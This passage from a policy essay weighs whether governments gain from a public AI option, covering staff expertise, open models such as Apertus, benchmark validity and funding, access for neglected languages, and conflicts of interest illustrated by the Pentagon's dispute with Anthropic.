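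Purchasing terms could stop governments from turning to open-source AI. In August 2026 Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to proposed US government contract terms that might exclude it, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The government had already revised the terms once. If the final version excluded open models, federal offices would lose the alternative that is hardest for a company to withdraw.

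### Staff who understand the technology

People who have run an AI service know which contract terms matter and how long it would take to replace a supplier. Sitaraman and Parek plausibly warn that outsourcing erodes this knowledge, but their study compares programmes without measuring what officials know. A government that outsources can also hire experts to manage its contracts.

Sitaraman and Parek's account of Dawn, a public supercomputer at the University of Cambridge, shows how such expertise can affect a purchase. Dawn's designers chose Intel's chips over Nvidia's because they worried that Nvidia's proprietary software would tie them to its hardware. Intel's equivalent is open source and also runs on other companies' chips. An official who compared only price and speed could easily have missed the risk of being tied to Nvidia. Sitaraman and Parek say it isn't yet clear whether the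 choice will affect the computer's long-term competitiveness.

The Department of Defense's experience shows that a government needs expertise even when it has several good suppliers. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's own platform, which didn't let staff build AI agents or use AI inside their email. Switching to another company's model would not fix that.

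A government can acquire much of this knowledge without a public chatbot. Schneier and colleagues want it to recruit technical staff, train existing civil servants and share what they learn across agencies. Regulators and testing bodies can employ people who know the models well, but these staff would have less of the experience with outages, unexpected bills and users' complaints that comes from running a service. An internal service for a few thousand officials would probably provide enough of that experience, and its users couldn't switch to ChatGPT unless their employer allowed it.

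Lost expertise takes the longest to replace. A government can rent chips and download a model within days, but it may need years to assemble a team that works well together. If it closes its only public project, the staff will probably move to private companies, and officials will then depend on those companies to explain their own products.

### A system outsiders can inspect

With a fully open model such as Apertus, researchers can look for the source of an error in the training data, and writers can check whether the developers used their work. One such model is enough for research, even if few people use it, but training each new generation takes a team and tens of millions of dollars.

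Apertus gives a government only indirect leverage over OpenAI. It shows that a developer can publish its data and still produce a useful model, but inspecting it doesn't reveal how OpenAI trained GPT-6. OpenAI could reply that the same openness would make its models worse or help its competitors. The first claim is hard to refute because Apertus performs worse than the best private models, although it was also trained with far less computing power.

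Open-weight models are a partial substitute for a public one. Researchers can study how they behave and what happens inside them, but usually can't see the data they were trained on. Independent tests reveal less about why a model behaves as it does, but they also work on closed models, which most people use.

Good tests are expensive to maintain. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a test score with a simple equation:

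Score = true quality + systematic bias + (random error ÷ validity)

Validity is high when the questions are hard enough to separate the best models and developers haven't trained on them. Suppose random error typically shifts a score by two points when validity is 1. If models improve until many of the questions are too easy and validity falls to 0.5, the typical error doubles to four points. A three-point lead, which used to be fairly good evidence of a better model, is then much weaker evidence.

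Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies will spend too little on keeping tests valid, because many of those who benefit don't pay. Suppose a set of new questions costs $1 million to write and is worth $4 million to governments, customers and researchers. A company that could collect only a fifth of that value, or $800,000, wouldn't write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that test makers can't collect the full value, so their argument doesn't establish how large the shortfall is. But it is a good reason for governments to pay for tests whether or not they also train models.

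Tests can't be as open as Apertus, because developers can train on any questions they can see. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping current questions secret and publishing the procedures, which means the public has to trust the testers. The public would also have to trust the auditors under a law that makes companies show them their training data. Audits would cover the models people actually use, so they are more valuable for regulation than one transparent public model, although the public model is better for people who want to check for themselves.

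### Access for people whom companies don't serve

Private companies may neglect people who cost more to serve than they bring in. Sitaraman and Parek say many of India's indigenous languages are unlikely to get support from traditional private companies, and India's programme includes plans for public models for them. Schneier says a public agency could decide fairly who gets access when computing power is scarce.

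Free private chatbots already reach more than a billion people, so they leave fairly few users unserved while they stay free. These users include speakers of some minor languages and offices that can't send documents abroad. A niche service can meet their needs, as SEA-LION and Apertus do. A government would need a mass service only if companies ended free access or stopped serving its country.

A government could also pay a private company to provide access, as Innisfil did with Uber, but it might then have to ration the service. Innisfil's basic limit of 30 subsidised trips a month was too low for someone commuting five days a week, who makes about 42.

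A government that owns or rents a fixed number of chips knows its bill in advance, but its AI service responds more slowly when too many people use it at once. A government that buys subscriptions for its citizens, as Malta did, can expand access quickly, but would be wise to arrange an alternative before the contract ends.

Regulation is less effective at securing access to AI than access to telephones. A telephone company with cables in the ground can't easily leave a country that makes it serve remote villages, but an AI company can block a small country's users within a day and lose little revenue. Open weights help more than regulation, because a university can download a model and adapt it to a neglected language.

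### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that a company has no reason to fear a service its customers would never use. The record so far supports them. No public model affected the outcome of the disputes over Claude, the federal price rises or the June export order. The US government got its discounts because it was a large customer, and it replaced Claude with other private models. Running a bus service with nearly half a million trips a day didn't get San Francisco any data from Uber.

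No government in those disputes had a capable public model ready to use, so the record can't show what one would have achieved. A fallback is also useful if it keeps a ministry's essential work going while the ministry looks for another supplier, even if it puts no pressure on the company. This is a sound defence of a tested internal system, but it does little to support the idea that a lightly used public chatbot will make OpenAI behave better.

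A more serious objection is that a public option could make the state a worse regulator, because the state would be competing with the companies it regulates. It might write safety rules that suit its own model, or hesitate to investigate its own service for leaking people's conversations. If the service ran on Amazon's computers, officials might also go easy on Amazon.

The United Arab Emirates has an extreme version of this conflict. Sitaraman and Parek describe members of its royal families who invest privately in AI while heading government agencies that can guide regulation. The conflict is strongest where officials or the state profit from AI, which is also why Sanders and Schneier oppose large public shareholdings.

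A small public service that earns no profit gives a government much less temptation to distort AI policy in its favour. A service too weak to influence companies can't be valuable enough to distort the whole of AI policy, although officials may protect a failing project to avoid embarrassment. A government can reduce the risk further by putting the service and the regulator under different ministers and applying the same safety and privacy rules to public and private models.

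Governments without a public option have conflicts of interest too. Sitaraman and Parek warn that a state that depends on a few suppliers may regulate them leniently. The Department of Defense instead used a security law against a supplier, Anthropic, in a contract dispute. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the government's actions unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement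 of restrictions" was not that kind of risk under the law.

The dispute also shows that giving a government more leverage doesn't always benefit the public. Anthropic could object to mass surveillance because it controlled the product. If the department had trained and run its own model, no supplier could have refused. Froman points out that the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, which leaves the government to improvise with export controls and supply chain rules. A government therefore needs laws that limit what it may do with a public model, and courts that can enforce them, before it builds one for the police or the army.
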